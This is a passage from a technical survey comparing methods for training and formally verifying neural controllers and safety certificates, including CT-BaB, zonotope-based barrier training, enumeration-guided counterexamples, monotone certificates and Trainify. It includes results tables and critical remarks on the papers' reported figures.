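| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB has the larger region and the faster proof in every row. On the quadrotor, the proof is about 80 times as fast and the region is more than 16 times as large. With lidar, the proof is 11 times as fast and the region is 164 times as large. However, α,β-CROWN found no proof within 12 hours in the lidar case without the regions handed over.

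Volume ratios exaggerate differences in width when there are many variables. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is on average only 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and the quadrotor's region without lidar is 1.6 times as wide. The lidar regions are also very small compared with the box they lie in. CT-BaB's covers about 0.1 per cent of it and that of Yang and colleagues less than 0.001 per cent, compared with 88 and 41 per cent for the pendulum with large torque.

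The baseline figures for the pendulum with only its angle visible are not quite consistent. The region has a volume of 6.26, but the whole box that Yang and colleagues list for the network with the 94-second proof has a volume of about 2.5. The region may belong to another of their networks, since they also trained networks for this pendulum on larger boxes.

According to the first version of the CT-BaB paper, both methods used κ = 0 for the quadrotor without lidar. With κ = 0, the condition only requires that V not increase. This keeps the quadrotor inside S but does not, on its own, prove that it reaches the target. The revised paper doesn't give the value of κ. If it was still zero, the comparison between the methods remains fair, but the guarantee is weaker than the one in the theory.

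The savings in verification come at the cost of longer training on the larger systems:

| System | Yang: training | Yang: total | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: total | Regions at start | Regions at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 8.4 min | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 1.7 min | 58,080 | 68,686 |
| Path following, large torque | 12.4 min | 13.1 min | 3.3 min | 3.4 min | 40,400 | 596,100 |
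| Pendulum, only angle visible | 7.3 min | 8.8 min | 11.8 min | 11.9 min | 19,200 | 3.4 million |
| Quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.24 h | 1.5 h | 1.51 h | 46,336 | 29.0 million |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 7.5 min | 9.02 h | 2.0 h | 2.8 h | 44,032 | 20.4 million |

Counting both training and verification, CT-BaB is faster on the two systems with two variables, where its training is shorter, and on the quadrotor with lidar, where it saves about eight hours of verification. It takes longer than counterexample training on the remaining two systems, even though its proof for the other quadrotor is 80 times as fast. Faster proofs matter more if developers have to repeat them, for example to find the largest ρ that the verifier can handle.

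Training on bounds also leaves many regions for the verifier to check. For the quadrotor with lidar, 6 per cent of the regions, or about 1.2 million, were still unproven when training ended. To settle them, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion smaller regions, more than 2,000 for each. For the quadrotor without lidar, it examined 154 million smaller regions.

CT-BaB also succeeded on a drone model called PVTOL, where an older method, DITL, had only appeared to work. Yang and colleagues found a programming error in DITL. Its proof was supposed to leave out a small box around the target, in which all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value, but the program left out every state in which any one variable was that small. With each variable running from −1 to 1, it left out about 47 per cent of the volume instead of a millionth. After the correction, DITL could no longer train a controller for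 this drone. CT-BaB trained one in about an hour, and α,β-CROWN verified it in 16 seconds.

### How much of the lead comes from the bounds?

Besides its use of bounds, CT-BaB differs from the method of Yang and colleagues in that it includes counterexamples in its loss, enlarges the region differently, starts from random weights, and does some of the verifier's work in advance.

The counterexamples probably contribute little. The violation at a state found by PGD can never exceed the certified bound for the same region, so with λ = 0.0001 the PGD term is at most a ten-thousandth of the term for the bounds. In the first version, Shi and colleagues used the largest PGD violation instead of the average, so with 30,000 regions in a batch, that one violation could contribute up to three times as much to the loss as all the bounds together. Of the five systems that both versions report, only path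 following with large torque ended with a smaller region in the revised version, 20.79 instead of 21.60. However, other settings also changed between the versions, and neither reports a run without the PGD term.

The head start matters a lot for some systems. Without it, the quadrotor's proof takes 144 seconds instead of 49, still far below 1.1 hours. For the lidar system, the verifier finds a proof only with the head start. But it had to prove a region 164 times as large as the baseline's, so this does not show that CT-BaB's lidar network is harder to verify. Shi and colleagues could have lowered ρ until the two regions were equally large and timed both proofs, but they do not report such a test.

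Changes in software or hardware may explain another part of the speed-up. The baseline times in the first table match those Yang and colleagues published in 2024. In the first version of CT-BaB, the proof for the pendulum took 32 seconds, which Shi and colleagues attributed largely to launching the verifier. The whole proof now takes 12.4 seconds without a head start and 1.8 seconds with one, so launching must have become faster. The comparison in the first version is less affected by this problem, since it used the same model of graphics card as the baseline and no regions were handed over. In that comparison, the quadrotor's proof was almost six times as fast as the baseline's (11.5 minutes against 1.1 hours) and covered a region 16 times as large.

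Both versions give the size of the quadrotor's region as exactly 54.39, although training ended with 34.1 million regions in one and 29.0 million in the other. Two separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely. The figure may be left over from the earlier network, in which case the size of the region covered by the 49-second proof is uncertain.

The only ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, is in the first version and concerns the splitting. It used the quadrotor:

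| Splitting during training | Regions at end | Proved, all regions | Proved, regions that may overlap S | Final proof | Volume of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut for the loss | 34.1 million | 88.18% | 86.95% | yes | 54.39 |
| None, fine grid from the start | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.29% | no | 0.08 |
| Always along the longest side | 20.5 million | 90.05% | 55.62% | no | 0.0095 |

With a fixed grid, certified training did worse than counterexample training. S was much smaller than the 3.29 that Yang and colleagues obtained, and the verifier could not prove the property even on this smaller S. The property was proved for almost all regions, but most of these lay outside S, where it holds automatically. When bounds are loose, shrinking S is the easiest way for training to lower them. Raising the weight of the size term did not help, because training then failed to converge and left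 many counterexamples. The advantage of CT-BaB therefore depends on combining bounds with well-chosen cuts.

Training does not need certified bounds to produce a controller with a large region of attraction. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers without them in two stages. The first stage estimates the region of attraction with a Lyapunov function that stays below 1 inside the region and approaches 1 at its edge. It trains on states from both sides of that edge, and it enlarges the training box whenever a simulated trajectory leaves the box and still returns to the target. The second stage uses counterexamples from PGD to remove the remaining violations.

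The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from the earlier methods in the comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the small regions of earlier work mainly to the choice of training box and training states. They found that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Their systems change continuously instead of in steps, so the sizes are not directly comparable with those in the tables above. Still, the result makes it doubtful that CT-BaB's larger regions come mainly from its bounds. The bounds more plausibly explain its faster proofs, because training lowers the same kind of quantity that the verifier later computes.

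A tutorial from May 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), favours certified training. It says that counterexample training usually needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. It recommends training on bounds, with counterexamples as an additional safeguard, and reports that this made a quadrotor controller five times as fast to verify. That figure matches the first version of CT-BaB, but the revised version gives a factor of 80. The tutorial's judgement is not independent, since Haoyu Li and Huan Zhang worked on both the tutorial and CT-BaB. Zhang, Zhouxing Shi and Cho-Jui Hsieh were also co-authors of the counterexample method used as the baseline, so the comparison is largely between two methods from overlapping teams.

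### Why the systems stay small

The systems in these comparisons have at most eight variables. That is progress over earlier counterexample methods with exact solvers, which had trouble beyond two to four, but a robot arm or a camera image has many more. CT-BaB's starting grid is much coarser for systems with more variables. With two variables, 58,080 regions divide each variable into about 240 pieces, while with eight, 44,032 regions allow fewer than four pieces each.

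Other ways of using bounds lead to similar growth. In *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a measure of distance, and use bounds to prove that trajectories move closer together. Certifying a whole region at once takes 2ⁿ separate checks, which a graphics card runs in parallel.

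Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the values of neurons inside the network, as verifiers for image classifiers do, instead of on the state variables. They have not yet tried this during training, and they warn that verification may still fail when a system has too many variables.

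## Safety certificates for moving systems: two proposals of 2026

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles at a target. Designers often need only a proof that the machine never enters a forbidden state, which a barrier certificate provides. This certificate is a function B over the machine's states, often a small neural network, whose sign separates every state the machine can reach from every unsafe state. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to train such functions. One replaces counterexamples with bounds over sets of states, and the other keeps counterexamples but draws them from whole regions.

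### A boundary the system cannot cross

For a system whose state x changes continuously at the rate f(x), B must meet three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the system's motion makes B fall.

To get from an initial state to an unsafe one, the system would have to pass through B = 0 while B was rising, which the third condition rules out. The Lie derivative is the rate at which B changes along the motion. It is the sum, over all variables, of the slope of B in each variable times that variable's rate of change.

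In a water tank five metres deep, the level x changes by 1 − 0.5x metres per minute. The level starts between 0 and 1 metres and must stay below 4. The function B(x) = x − 3 is a barrier certificate because it is at most −2 at the start, it is at least 1 in the unsafe range, and the level falls by 0.5 metres per minute at x = 3, where B is zero. B(x) = x − 1.5 is also negative at the start and positive in the unsafe range, but it is not a barrier certificate because the level is still rising at 1.5 metres. The water settles at 2 metres, so any boundary above 2 and below 4 works.

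The usual way to find B, described in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), is the counterexample loop (CEGIS) with a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic as the verifier. FOSSIL, a tool Abate helped develop, works this way.

The check can take a lot of computation because a ReLU network has many linear pieces. The verifier in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses interval bounds to find one piece to check. It then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found all the pieces it has to check, and solves a separate problem on each.

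### Zero loss as the proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the separate check by computing the training loss on sets of states, represented as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points obtained by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each vector multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A box is the special case with one vector along each axis.

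The factors record how quantities depend on each other. In the toy warning system, the speed is v = 2.5 + 2.5a and the direction is θ = 1.5 + b, where a and b are the factors. This gives p1 = 3.25 + 2.5a + 0.5b and p2 = 1 + 2.5a − b. The speed cancels in the difference p1 − p2 = 2.25 + 1.5b, which gives the exact range of 0.75 to 3.75. Interval arithmetic treats p1 and p2 as unrelated and gives the wider range of −4.25 to 8.75. Zonotopes are exact only for linear layers, so each nonlinear function adds an error term.

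The first two conditions need one bound each. The loss is positive if the lower bound of B over the unsafe states is not above zero, or if the upper bound of B over the initial states is above zero. The third condition is harder because the set of states where B = 0 changes whenever the weights change. At every training step, the program splits the state space into pieces, discards those on which B cannot be zero, and uses the shared factors to trim the rest. It then computes an upper bound on the Lie derivative over each remaining piece, and any bound that is not below zero adds to the loss.

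Suppose that, for the tank, the program has narrowed the boundary of B(x) = x − 3 only to levels between 1 and 5. The Lie derivative then ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the loss is positive even though the certificate is valid. Narrowing the piece to levels between 2.5 and 3.5 changes the range to −0.75 to −0.25, and the loss falls to zero. As in ART, a total loss of zero proves all the conditions, so training can stop without calling a verifier.

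Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried this on 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random starting networks for each. Every run ended in a proof. The table compares their average times with FOSSIL's. "Rounds" are FOSSIL's cycles of training and verification.

| System | Variables | Hidden layers in B | Set-based: time | FOSSIL: time | FOSSIL: success | FOSSIL: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
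| Three Sets | 2 | 0 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 1 | 0.6 s | 2.8 s | 100% | 3.6 |
| Darboux | 2 | 1 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 90% | 8.3 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 100% | 2.1 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 1 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% | 1.3 |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% | 4.9 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 0 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% | 11.2 |
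| Peruffo | 8 | 0 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% | 17.4 |
| Ratschan (four systems) | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 0.5–1.1 s | 0.9–1.6 s | 100% | 1.0 |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although the paper calls it "consistently slower". On the four Ratschan systems, its first candidate was always valid, so no counterexample influenced the training. The Peruffo systems provide the best evidence for the set-based method, because FOSSIL needed more rounds on them as the number of variables grew. SynNBC, another counterexample-based tool, took 25.6 seconds on the eight-variable version. It handles only polynomial dynamics with one initial set and one unsafe set, and it solved five of the 13 systems. FOSSIL ran on a laptop with a newer and more powerful processor, so hardware does not explain its slower times.

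For every system with more than three variables, the certificate was a single linear layer, a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. With nine variables, training adjusts just ten numbers. Such a function has the same slope everywhere, and its bounds over a box are exact. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the method scales for certificates with hidden layers. FOSSIL was faster on three of the five systems whose certificates had hidden layers.

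Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tried certificates with hidden layers on the four-variable Peruffo system. The success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 30 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings, and the average time rose from about a second to between 47 and 440 seconds. The perfect record in the main experiment is also partly due to selection, because they used the network and splitting settings that worked best for each system.

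In a related experiment from *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained on bounds for systems with random disturbances, where a certificate can guarantee only a probability. The certificate is a function V that must never be negative. It must be at most 1 at the start, at least β in the unsafe states, and fall on average until the system reaches its goal. With β = 20, V can climb from 1 to 20 in at most one run in twenty, so the system reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The certificate must be curved because the unsafe states surround the safe ones.

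Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and train on interval bounds until the loss is zero. They also prove, as a partial converse, that if a network meets all the conditions with some margin, its loss approaches zero as the cells shrink. This does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

They compared their method, which trains on bounds, with one that trains on sampled states and verifies afterwards, on a system that can be extended with more variables. With two variables, training on bounds took 13.9 seconds and used 607 cells, while the other method took 53.5 seconds and used 92,911 cells. With three, training on bounds took about 11 minutes and the other method ran out of memory. Training on bounds took 71 minutes with four variables and almost 32 hours with five. On a two-variable pendulum, it was slower than the other method, taking 423 seconds against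 129.

For ten variables, Kong and colleagues instead checked the conditions at a million random states. This shows with near certainty that the conditions hold on all but about 0.013 per cent of the state space, but it does not prove safety, because the system may pass through the remaining states.

### Counterexamples from whole regions

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, keep the counterexample loop but change where the counterexamples come from. Their certificate, for a discrete-time system with a fixed controller, is a network V that defines a region C of states where V(x) ≤ 0. Every state in C must be safe, and a system in C must still be in C one step later. No initial set is given, so the aim is to make C as large as possible. They measure the share of safe states that C contains, counting a state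 as safe if a simulation from it runs for 100 steps without a violation.

In the existing method, PGD supplies the counterexamples. Whenever it misses the violations that remain, the loop calls the slow verifier too early, gets back a single counterexample and returns to training. Computing the whole set of violating states exactly is intractable in general, so Clement and colleagues approximate it:

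1. Sample states from the whole state space and label each according to whether it breaks a condition under the current V.
2. Train many randomised decision trees to predict the labels. A tree asks a series of questions about single variables, such as whether an angle is below 0.2, and so divides the state space into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating. With high confidence, these cover a chosen share of the violating volume, for example 95 per cent.
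4. Draw states evenly from these boxes, keep those that really break a condition, and retrain V on them. If there are too few, try small changes to earlier counterexamples.
5. When several rounds in a row produce no counterexample, call the verifier. A proof ends the loop, and a counterexample goes back into training.

The training program uses these boxes only to decide where to look. They are not abstractions, because they can miss violations and can also include states that satisfy both conditions. The proof comes from the verifier at the end, which uses mixed-integer linear programming.

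The table compares this enumeration with PGD for networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It gives averages over three random starts.

| System | Variables | PGD: safe states in C | PGD: total time | PGD: verifier calls | Enumeration: safe states in C | Enumeration: total time | Enumeration: verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 1.0 | 97.4% | 108 s | 1.0 |
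| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 1.3 | 94.6% | 1,287 s | 1.0 |
| Model racing car | 4 | no proof | time limit | – | 61.6% | 1,729 s | 6.3 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 4.7 | 45.0% | 1,970 s | 2.0 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 9.0 | 69.9% | 1,732 s | 7.0 |

Enumeration was two to nearly five times as fast on the four systems that both methods certified. The region was clearly larger only for the robot arm. It was slightly smaller for the cart, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Clement and colleagues attribute the cart result to the shape of the boxes, which fit a curved boundary poorly.

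The PGD times vary widely, with standard deviations of 6,569 seconds for the unicycle and 10,340 for the robot arm. These are possible only if some runs took longer than the limit of 150 minutes (9,000 seconds) that Clement and colleagues set, so the limit cannot have covered the whole of every run. This makes PGD's failure on the racing car hard to interpret. The final proofs took between 3 and 77 seconds on average, so most of the time went into training, searching and any earlier calls to the verifier. The paper doesn't report these separately.

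Another test replaced the boxes with random sampling from the whole state space. On the pendulum, this raised the number of training rounds only from 1,563 to 1,934. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certificate within 5,000 rounds, while enumeration produced one in 2,129. The boxes therefore help more when the system has more variables.

Clement and colleagues also used the racing-car certificate as a safety filter. The filter lets the main controller's command through if the next state stays in C, and otherwise switches to the backup controller for which the verifier checked the certificate. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the main controller alone crashed every time, the backup alone crashed four times, and the filtered system never crashed. The backup's crashes show that the proof did not fully apply to this simulation, which included obstacles, disturbances and a steering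 delay. The verifier had checked a neural approximation of a simplified car in a corridor of constant width. The filter also braked when the car was predicted to leave C. The proof does not cover this rule, so braking may explain part of the filter's success.

The two proposals have not been tested against each other, and their published figures cannot replace a direct comparison. Kranzlmüller and colleagues fix the initial and unsafe sets in advance and do not measure how large a region their certificates prove safe. Clement and colleagues measure that region but compare only methods that train on individual states. In the closest existing comparison, CT-BaB's, bounds did better, but the task was stability rather than safety. A fair test would train the same network on the same system with each method, zonotope bounds and enumerated counterexamples, and include the time for the final proof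 in both totals. The methods could also be combined, since Clement and colleagues suggest replacing their boxes with zonotopes.

### When two corners settle a box

For some systems, checking finitely many points is enough to prove safety. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In their traffic model, more cars on one stretch of road now never mean fewer cars on any stretch later. The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state at least as high in all variables is unsafe too, as is the case when "unsafe" means congestion above a threshold.

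Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, a function B that never falls when a variable rises. Restricting the search to monotone functions therefore excludes no safe system. They cover the state space with boxes and use two corners of each, the bottom corner, where every variable is at its lowest, and the top corner, where every variable is at its highest. In slightly simplified form, they choose a threshold δ and check three things:

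- B is at most δ at the top corner of every box that covers initial states.
- B is above δ at the bottom corner of every box that covers unsafe states.
- If B is at most δ at the bottom corner of a box, it is also at most δ one step after the top corner.

The third check covers every state in the box. Suppose x is a state in the box with B(x) ≤ δ. The bottom corner is no higher than x, so B is also at most δ at that corner, and the check applies. The state that follows x is no higher than the state that follows the top corner, so B is at most δ at the state that follows x. This argument uses only two of the 2ⁿ corners of a box with n variables.

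If the water level in the tank is x metres, half a minute later it is approximately 0.75x + 0.5. With B(x) = x, δ = 3 and boxes that meet at 1, 3.2 and 4 metres, the second box passes because its top leads to 2.9. The third box starts above 3, so it needs no check. If the second and third boxes were a single box from 1 to 4, its top would lead to 3.5 and the check would fail, even though the certificate is valid. Coarse boxes can still cause false alarms in this way.

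This narrows the gap between checking points and checking regions. Over a box, a monotone function takes its lowest value at the bottom corner and its highest at the top. The largest value at the tested points, the true maximum and the interval bound are therefore equal. This fits Mao and colleagues' condition for exact intervals, since a network without negative weights has no paths that cancel each other. The remaining looseness comes from the third check, which combines the bottom corner of a box with the top one.

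Training adds up the violations at the corners, and a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. If training stalls, the program shrinks or splits the boxes. The method needs no formula for the dynamics, only a simulator that it can run from the corners. ReLU networks without negative weights can represent only convex functions, so Alavi and colleagues combine several monotone networks by taking the minimum of their outputs. Two older monotone designs produced no certificate within 12 hours on either of two large systems.

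Checking over more steps reduces the number of boxes. A busy road may take many steps to clear, so a large box can fail the one-step check but pass a longer one. The longer check tests whether B stays at or below δ at the next step, assuming it has done so for a number of steps. For a road with two stretches, the one-step check needed 103,000 boxes, while with 100 steps the method needed four boxes and five corner points and verified safety in 0.05 seconds.

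The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables in 13 minutes and a road with 1,000 stretches in nine minutes. On a population model, it took 5 seconds with two variables and 10 seconds with a hundred. FOSSIL took 47.5 seconds with two variables and found no certificate within 12 hours with three. But in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' experiment, FOSSIL solved a nine-variable system in 1.6 seconds, so the number of variables is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

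Monotone systems also allow simpler proofs. If one step from some state z leads to a state no higher than z, a system that starts below z can never rise above it. In the tank, one step from 3 metres leads to 2.75, which proves safety without any training. Alavi and colleagues compare their method only with tools that do not exploit monotonicity, so it is unclear how much the neural certificate adds to these simpler proofs.

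They also assume the system is monotone, because finitely many simulator runs cannot confirm that it is. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it. But their experiments cover only systems that are already monotone.

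## Reinforcement learning: counterexamples that refine the abstraction

Many controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in a simulator and receives a reward, a number that measures its success. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action for each state, to raise the total reward. A policy can earn a high reward and still be unsafe. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six policies for cart-pole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward is the number of steps before a failure, up to 500, and all six policies averaged at least 490. Yet the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and one policy failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

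*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses both counterexamples and an abstraction in its training loop. In the repair methods described earlier, which Boetius and Leue (2024) extended to reinforcement learning agents, a counterexample adds a penalty to the loss and so changes the weights directly. Trainify instead uses the counterexample to choose which regions of the abstraction to split. The weights change only when the agent then continues training on the finer regions.

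### One action for each box

Trainify divides the system's states into boxes, which Jin and colleagues call abstract states. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the agent with a standard algorithm, but give the network only the limits of the box that contains the current state. A system with n variables thus needs 2n inputs.
2. For each box that the system can reach, look up the network's action and compute a range for each variable that contains every possible next state. Draw an arrow to every box that these ranges overlap.
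3. Pass this diagram to a model checker, a program that decides whether every path through a finite system obeys a property.
4. If the property holds on every path, stop. Otherwise, split the boxes where it fails and resume training.

The diagram's arrows include every move the real system can make, so a proof for the diagram also holds for the real system. The loop adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique in model checking.

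Boxes make verification easier because the network receives the same input everywhere in a box and therefore chooses the same action. The verifier needs to run the network only once per box and never has to bound its outputs. What remains is ordinary physics with a constant action. In the mountain car task, for example, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. From positions between 0 and 0.2 and velocities between 0 and 0.02, an action of 0.001 leads to positions between 0 and 0.22 and velocities between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which does not follow from its own formula.)

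Without boxes, a verifier has to bound the network's actions over a set of states, feed that range into the physics, and repeat this at every step. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the error margin on the action grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth, when the margin for the physics was only ±0.46. Real errors can also build up over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

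### An example with three boxes

Suppose a cart starts somewhere in the first two metres of a track. It has to stop at a dock between 6 and 8 metres without reaching the wall at 8 metres. At each step, the agent moves it forward by 0, 2, 3 or 4 metres. Each box includes its lower limit but not its upper one, and training has produced this policy:

| Box | Move | Possible next positions | Arrows to |
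|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 0 to 2 m | 2 m | 2 to 4 m | Middle |
| Middle, 2 to 6 m | 4 m | 6 to 10 m | Dock, wall |
| Dock, 6 to 8 m | 0 m | 6 to 8 m | Dock |

The model checker finds a path from Start through Middle to the wall. Each arrow on the path matches a real move, but the counterexample is spurious because no cart can make both moves in succession. Carts from Start enter Middle below 4 metres, and only carts at 4 metres or beyond hit the wall from Middle. Splitting Middle at 4 metres removes the counterexample without changing the policy, because carts from Start then enter only the lower half, from which a 4-metre move leads to the dock.

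Now suppose the agent moves the cart 3 metres from Start. A cart that begins at 1.5 metres goes to 4.5 and then to 8.5, so this time the counterexample is real. No single move would take every cart in Middle to the dock, since a cart at 2 metres needs 4 metres and a cart just short of 6 can safely move only 2. A 2-metre move would be safe throughout the box, but because the whole box shares one action, carts in the lower half would be slower, needing two moves to reach the dock.

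Splitting Middle at 4 metres lets the agent move 4 metres in the lower half and 2 in the upper half, but doesn't force it to. If the agent keeps the 4-metre move in the upper half, carts there will hit the wall no matter how finely the program splits the boxes. The agent has to learn the 2-metre move from the reward, and Trainify does not add a penalty for breaking the property.

### Spurious counterexamples and where to split

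The usual CEGAR procedure first checks whether a real run matches the counterexample. Jin and colleagues skip this check because the program has only the box in which a run began, not the exact state. Trainify splits the boxes whether or not a real run matches. This can add rounds of training and verification, but Jin and colleagues argue that the finer boxes also improve the agent's performance.

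To limit the number of boxes, Trainify splits them only along the variables that appear in the property. If the property is that the mountain car eventually reaches a certain position, Trainify splits along position but never velocity, even where the best action depends on velocity. ART instead chooses each split by its estimated effect on the certified bound.

A policy trained without boxes can produce another kind of spurious counterexample. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) apply CEGAR to trained networks, whose weights stay fixed. One abstract state can contain real states in which the network chooses different actions, so a counterexample may depend on an action that the network would not take in the real state. Their method also handles these counterexamples, and in their experiments it was the only one that proved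 any policy safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends the method to systems with random events, which makes refinement considerably more complicated. Trainify avoids this kind of spurious counterexample because every box has exactly one action.

### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six tasks with two to four variables and compared it with ordinary training. They checked the ordinarily trained agents with Verisig 2.0, a verifier that bounds the network. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems that must reach a target, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. Higher rewards are better, and where the table gives two, they are for a smaller and a larger network.

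| Task | Proved, Trainify | Proved, ordinary | Verification time per round, Trainify | Reward, Trainify | Reward, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6–29 s | −112, −110 | −116, −111 |
| Pendulum | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.2 s | −131 | −133 |
| Cart-pole | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 3,266 s | 500 | 500 |
| B1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4–89 s | −120, −117 | −120, −118 |
| B2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1–2 s | −29, −27 | −26, −24 |
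| Tora | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1,132–1,242 s | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The properties included reaching the hilltop, keeping the pendulum's angle within 90 degrees and staying inside a safe region. The properties for cart-pole and Tora covered only a limited number of steps. Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, while Verisig proved eight for the ordinary agents. These counts overstate the difference in safety, because Verisig did not support six of the other eight cases. It returned "unknown" for the remaining two, both on B2. Simulations found real failures in those two cases and in cart-pole, but none in the agents trained with Trainify.

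The boxes hardly affected the reward. They also made the agents less sensitive to small sensor errors, since a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same box as the true state. Trainify's verification time depended little on the size of the network. When Jin and colleagues enlarged the mountain car network from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time to prove that the car reaches the hilltop rose from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds with Trainify and from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds with Verisig.

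The paper reports neither the number of rounds nor the number of boxes, so the total amount of computation is unknown. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier version of the method with a fixed grid and no refinement, gives an idea of the numbers. The pendulum needed about 1,100 boxes and two seconds for the basic check. The mountain car needed 1.3 to 3.9 million boxes and between 19 minutes and an hour, even though its starting positions varied by only 0.0001. For cart-pole and a platoon of four cars with seven variables, the program reached its limit of 10 million boxes after four to six hours. It had found no violation by then, but this was not a proof because it had not checked all the reachable boxes.

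On mountain car and cart-pole, coarser grids would have reduced the reward. Refinement is meant to avoid this trade-off by using small boxes only where checking the property requires them. Trainify checked one of the same mountain car properties in 6 to 7 seconds per round, compared with 1,164 seconds for the fixed grid. Fewer boxes are a likely reason for the speedup, but the two experiments also used different model checkers.

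### A less favourable test

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, ran Trainify on the same six tasks with partly different properties. Trainify's agents satisfied the property in only three of seven cases, the same three in which ordinary training succeeded. On the pendulum, Trainify's average reward was −329, against −143 for ordinary training. Trainify should stop only once the property is proved, so the four failed runs presumably ended before the loop finished.

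Yang, Zheng and Chen attribute the failures to the lack of any mechanism that discourages unwanted actions, the same weakness as in the cart example. Their mountain car property, for instance, forbids accelerating to the left while the car is moving fast to the right at the bottom of the valley. Splitting boxes does not discourage that action. Their method, Reintrainer, adjusts the reward according to how badly an action breaks the property, and it satisfied all seven properties. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool, but it shows that Trainify's perfect record may not carry over to other properties and training settings.

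### Successors

Later work kept the idea of one action per box but changed or dropped the refinement. Tian and colleagues, from the same research group as Trainify, returned to a fixed grid in their tool BBReach. BBReach verified all 28 networks they trained for seven tasks with two to six variables. Among ordinarily trained networks of the same sizes, Polar verified 24 of 28, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it supports. For the largest network on a six-variable cruise control task, BBReach took 15 seconds on one processor core, compared with 677 for Polar and 2,617 for Verisig 2.0, although Polar was faster on some small networks. The boxes thus made verification easy even without refinement, which mainly helps to find a suitable box size. Tian and colleagues had to choose that size in advance.

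ReachECO, the tool from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, changes the actions of individual boxes without changing the boxes themselves. On a two-variable cruise control task, it repaired and certified five controllers in about two seconds each, changing the action in 8 per cent of the boxes. Retraining the same controllers on counterexamples, with BBReach as the verifier, also produced certified controllers, but took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97 per cent of the boxes. Both methods were given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. Without this information, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13 per cent.

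ReachECO also works without checking whether a counterexample is real. One simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO made the controller provably safe in 42 seconds by changing 39 boxes. The violation may have been too rare to appear in the samples, or it may have been spurious.

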